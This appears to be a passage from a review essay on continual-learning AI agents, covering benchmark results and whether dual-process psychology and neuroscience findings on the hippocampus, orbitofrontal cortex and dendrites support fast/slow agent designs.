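*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the longest stream of the three, with 120 professional tasks of five levels each. The agent must pass each level to reach the next, and it keeps its memory between tasks. In one task, it maintains the design of a computer chip. It identifies the bug fixes the chip needs, adapts them in a later level and finally writes a notice for customers.

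Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 performed best among 17 combinations of model and agent software. It passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when allowed a second attempt after feedback. With second attempts, it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

These scores don't show how much the agents learned from experience. With two attempts, the median agent passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and completed all five in 8.3%. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would show nearly the same drop, completing all five in 9.5% of tasks.

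With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels, while OpenClaw passed only 16.8%. The two programs differ in more than their memories, so memory may not explain the whole gap. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes measuring how much knowledge carried between tasks contributes by adding a matched run that restores the agent's initial memory before each task, but it does not include such a run.

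## Whether psychology and neuroscience support the designs

People keep learning for decades without losing most of what they know, so designers of learning agents often look to psychology and neuroscience for ideas. A program can work even if the theory that inspired it is wrong. Expert Iteration, for example, would still have beaten MoHex if people had only one way of thinking. But some papers also cite a theory as a reason to expect that dividing an agent into fast and slow systems will help. That reason is only as good as the evidence for the theory, and it applies only if the program shares the mechanism the theory describes.

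### Two types of thinking, or many

Kahneman called his two systems fictitious characters, a shorthand for describing behaviour. Some psychologists defend the stronger claim that people really have two types of thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, propose that rapid Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. They accept some criticisms of particular theories, but object that critics treat all dual-process theories as if they were the same.

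David Melnikoff and John Bargh published the best-known criticism of the two-type theory in 2018. A process can be intentional or not, controllable or not, conscious or not, and efficient or not. These features can combine in 16 ways, but under a strict two-type theory only two of the combinations should occur. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes an example from their paper, the bat-and-ball puzzle, that doesn't fit either one. People's first answer, ten cents, is uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to make them think of eight cents first. It is also intentional, because nobody thinks of ten cents without trying to solve the puzzle.

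Five psychologists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that dual-process theorists had already rejected the view under attack. The exchange ended with Melnikoff and Bargh's *The Insidious Number Two* (2018). An earlier defence of the theory, *Defining features versus incidental correlates of type 1 and type 2 processing*, reduces it to two defining features. Type 1 processes run autonomously, and Type 2 processes can keep an imagined situation separate from beliefs about the real one, which makes hypothetical thinking possible. Other features, such as speed, often accompany one type but don't define it.

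This narrower theory is easier to defend, but it also claims less. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argues that Evans and Stanovich's preferred model ends up resembling the single-process account they oppose. The theory also gives designers less to rely on, because if speed, effort and accuracy can vary separately in people, a designer can't assume that they go together in a program. In SOFAI, one of the "slow" solvers was three times as fast as the "fast" one.

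Wim De Neys questions a different assumption, that some answers come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. In experiments that he and Bence Bago published in 2017, people gave a first answer under time pressure while holding other information in memory, then a second answer with as much time as they wanted. Many of those whose second answer was logical had already given that answer the first time. De Neys also points out that if only deliberation can produce the right answer, it's unclear how people could detect that their intuitive answer is wrong before they switch to deliberation. He suggests that intuition often produces several answers, and that people deliberate when two of them are about equally strong.

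An engineer could test the same rule in a program. If the network gives its two best moves probabilities of 48% and 45%, the program searches, and if it gives them 95% and 2%, the program acts at once. The test would compare that program with one that makes the same number of searches at random moments. The rule would still fail on problems like the bat and ball whenever the network gives a wrong answer a high probability.

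### A preference for simple habits

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, ask why an agent should have two processes at all. They start with two recurrent networks that have the same structure and receive the same inputs. One produces a default policy. The other produces a control policy, which replaces the default and chooses the action. Training maximises

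average reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + KL divergence of the control policy from the default)

where λ sets the importance of simplicity. To keep the default simple, training adds noise to that network's weights and favours high noise, which limits how much information the weights can carry. The formula adapts a principle from information theory, that the best description of some data minimises the length of a general rule plus the length of the corrections to it.

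Suppose a robot's goal is on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10%, and a cue always shows which. If the default policy ignores the cue and goes left with 90% probability, the control policy diverges from it by 0.11 units when the goal is on the left and 2.30 when it is on the right, an average of 0.33. If the default goes each way with 50% probability, the divergence is always 0.69. A default that followed the cue could reduce the divergence to zero, but its network would have to carry more information. The best compromise is often a default that acts as a habit for the common case, with a control policy that handles exceptions.

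The trained agents developed this division by themselves. In a navigation task with a frequent goal and a rare one, only the control network represented the current goal. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled that network, the agent ignored the cue and went to the frequent goal. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex often make a similar mistake and head for familiar places. In the Stroop task, where a person must name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, the default network responded to the word rather than its ink colour. The two policies disagreed most when the word and the colour conflicted, which is also when people are slowest.

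The agent formed habits slowly. After longer training, it took longer to give up an action that no longer affected the reward, because its default policy had gradually come to copy that action. The part that resembles System 1 therefore learns slowly, as it does in the chess master, while the part that resembles System 2 adapts quickly.

The simplicity preference also helped the agent learn new tasks. After learning to reach some squares of a divided grid, it found the shortest routes to other squares in fewer trials than an agent with the same two networks but no such preference. Two networks alone therefore did not produce the benefit. FAME already discourages its fast learner from departing from the slow policy early in some tasks, so a natural next experiment would be to add a complexity penalty to that slow policy.

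The theory is less secure as an account of people. Moskovitz and colleagues chose well-known findings and showed that the agent reproduces their general pattern, but did not fit the numbers. In a task that separates planning from habit, the two networks divided the work cleanly only with some settings, and many others produced a mixture. People also show mixtures, but a theory that allows both outcomes is harder to refute. Both networks also run at every step, so the model doesn't explain how a habit could save computation, which is the main reason for the division in SOFAI.

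### Two speeds in one brain region

Botvinick and colleagues' view that slow learning makes fast learning possible has more direct support from neuroscience. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) studied mice that chose between a left and a right water spout by licking. On each trial, the chance that an empty spout received water was either 60% on one side and 10% on the other, or 52.5% and 17.5%. These chances changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal.

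Within a session, a mouse had to use recent rewards to track which side was better. The mice improved at this over many daily sessions. Hattori and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task and changed the weights only between sessions of 500 trials, so within a session the networks could learn only through their activity.

Water stayed in a spout until the animal collected it, so a spout with a 10% chance of receiving water on each trial had a 61% chance of holding water after nine trials without a visit. The networks also learned to take advantage of this by alternating between the sides, but the mice apparently did not.

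Three experiments then tested what the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, contributes to each speed of learning:

| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block the strengthening of connections | After every choice, throughout 30 training sessions | Mice learned to use recent rewards more slowly |
| Block the strengthening of connections | In alternate sessions, after mice had become experts | No detectable change |
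| Silence the region's activity | Before about 13% of experts' choices | Recent rewards had almost no influence on those choices |

In the first two experiments, the researchers gave neurons a protein that, under blue light, inhibits an enzyme needed to strengthen connections but leaves existing connections intact. The five treated mice performed like the five control mice for the first five days, when neither group had learned much, and then fell behind. In the third experiment, when the region was silent, the mice fell back on a preference for one side that was unrelated to recent rewards, rather than choosing at random. They largely recovered on the next trials.

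These results fit the two loops of meta-reinforcement learning. Gradual changes to the connections build a network, and the activity of that network does the trial-by-trial learning. Both happen in the same region, so an agent with two speeds of learning may not need two separate learners. The networks of Duan and Wang are closer to this arrangement than DualNet is.

The match is incomplete. Blocking changes in the connections delayed learning but did not prevent it, and Hattori and colleagues expect that other regions take part. The protein also leaves some kinds of change unaffected, such as brief changes in how much signal a connection transmits, so expert mice may not rely on activity alone. As training went on, the networks' activity came to carry a clearer estimate of the difference in value between the two sides, but this signal did not become clearer in the mice, although two other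 value signals did. The mice also practised only a single task with changing odds, so the study doesn't show that slow learning prepares them for unfamiliar tasks.

### Exchange between hippocampus and neocortex

CLS theory concerns a different pair of regions. It predicts that the hippocampus passes memories to the neocortex during rest and sleep, and recordings from people support this. Schwimmbeck, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential coupling of sleep oscillations enables concept-neuron reactivation and supports information flow*, recorded 1,097 neurons in ten epilepsy patients over 21 nights. During ripples, which are short bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus, information flowed from the hippocampus to the cortex. Neurons that had responded to particular items in a memory task before sleep also tended to fire together. This joint firing was stronger across regions when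 ripples coincided with slow rhythms in the cortex, so the cortex may help control the exchange. These findings do not establish whether this coordination improves memory.

Other evidence suggests that the neocortex also influences the hippocampus, rather than just passively learning from it. Swanson, Chinigò and Levenstein (2025), in *Topography of putative bi-directional interaction*, report that hippocampal ripples can trigger quiet periods in the neocortex, and that the end of a quiet period can trigger ripples in the hippocampus.

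Gattas, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*, found two-way exchange in waking patients as well. Eight people with implanted electrodes looked at pictures of objects and later tried to distinguish them from similar pictures, succeeding only 42% of the time. When they first saw the pictures they would later distinguish correctly, influence was slightly stronger from hippocampus to neocortex than in the other direction. When they made the distinction, it was slightly stronger from neocortex to hippocampus. Gattas and colleagues suggest that the neocortex may start learning during the experience itself. If so, DualNet's practice of training both networks in the same step is closer to the brain than the original theory implied. But the differences were small, and the measure captures only the direction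 of influence, not what the signals contain.

The hippocampus can also keep information separate while using the same cells. In six mice, about a quarter of the memory cells in one part of the hippocampus handled both incoming messages and messages going out to the neocortex, according to NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Offer Blueprint for Smarter, More Flexible AI Systems*. The cells kept the messages apart by firing together in different patterns.

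A fast store also faces the conflict between stability and plasticity. In *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, Marcos (2026) found that less inhibition in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, helped mice distinguish similar experiences but made their memories more vulnerable to interference. More inhibition had the opposite effect. An engineer who adds an episodic memory to an agent faces a comparable choice about how similar two situations must be to share a record.

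### Protecting one branch at a time

SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) summarises a 2026 modelling study that offers a way to avoid forgetting without a second system. Neurons receive signals through branches called dendrites. In the model, inhibitory neurons determine which branches can change in a given context, while connections on the other branches stay the same.

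For example, a neuron might belong to one group of cells that represents robins and another that represents penguins. If its first branch learned about robins, inhibition can keep the connections on that branch from changing while the second branch learns about penguins. The model could recall what it had learned when given partial inputs, and it used sounds to separate images that it could not tell apart by sight.

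Experiments have not yet confirmed the mechanism, according to The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026). The review *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* describes some supporting evidence from a 2015 experiment, in which different movement tasks strengthened connections on separate dendritic branches in living animals. It also credits such findings with inspiring elastic weight consolidation, which has a mixed record in machines.

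Protecting branches solves only part of the problem that CLS theory addresses. Each connection still needs a learning rate, and no single rate can both average out noise and capture a one-off event. The model also needs a context signal to select the right branches, so an artificial agent without task labels would have to infer the context itself.

### Analogies that lead to a test

Tiwari and colleagues combine three distinctions in their account of Fast-Slow Training (FST). In the abstract, they give "System 1 vs 2" as an example of human learning at several time scales. Later they compare text to declarative knowledge, roughly knowing facts, and weights to procedural knowledge, roughly knowing how to do things. They then trace the division between fast and slow weights to CLS theory.

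These distinctions don't match one another. A written instruction is quick to learn but often takes effort to follow, as it does for the visitor who has to drive on the left. If either part of FST resembles System 1, it is the slowly trained weights, not the fast prompts. The prompts would correspond to the hippocampus in CLS, but they contain general warnings rather than records of single attempts. The comparison with declarative and procedural knowledge fits better, although a language model's weights also store many facts.

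Mixing the theories doesn't weaken FST's results, but it makes the analogy a poor guide to the design. CLS theory suggests moving what the prompts contain into the weights, a step Kahneman's account doesn't address. When Tiwari and colleagues tried a simple form of this transfer, it worked less well than training both the prompts and the weights for reward.

A borrowed theory is more useful when it specifies a mechanism that an experimenter can remove. CTDL's designers took two mechanisms from CLS theory, a memory that the agent consults and the replay of that memory to a network, but only consulting the memory turned out to matter much. In DualNet, by contrast, CLS theory suggested the two learners, but the label-free loss came from earlier machine learning findings, so the benefit of that loss is not evidence for the theory.

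Kim and Lee (2025), in *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents*, borrow a precise rule. Research on the prefrontal cortex suggests that the brain tracks how reliable habit and planning have recently been. Their agent, Meta-Dyna, does the same using each system's prediction errors, and calculates

value = *P* × planned value + (1 − *P*) × habitual value

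where *P* rises as planning becomes relatively more reliable. If planning gives an action a value of 8, habit gives it 4 and *P* is 0.75, the combined value is 7. Meta-Dyna outperformed the baseline algorithms on a two-step choice task, a grid world and a version of Pong with several goals.

An experimenter could measure how much the rule itself contributes by fixing *P* at its average value and leaving everything else unchanged. Kool and colleagues' work suggests another version, in which *P* also depends on the reward that planning could bring. The two accounts of the brain would then make different predictions about the same program.
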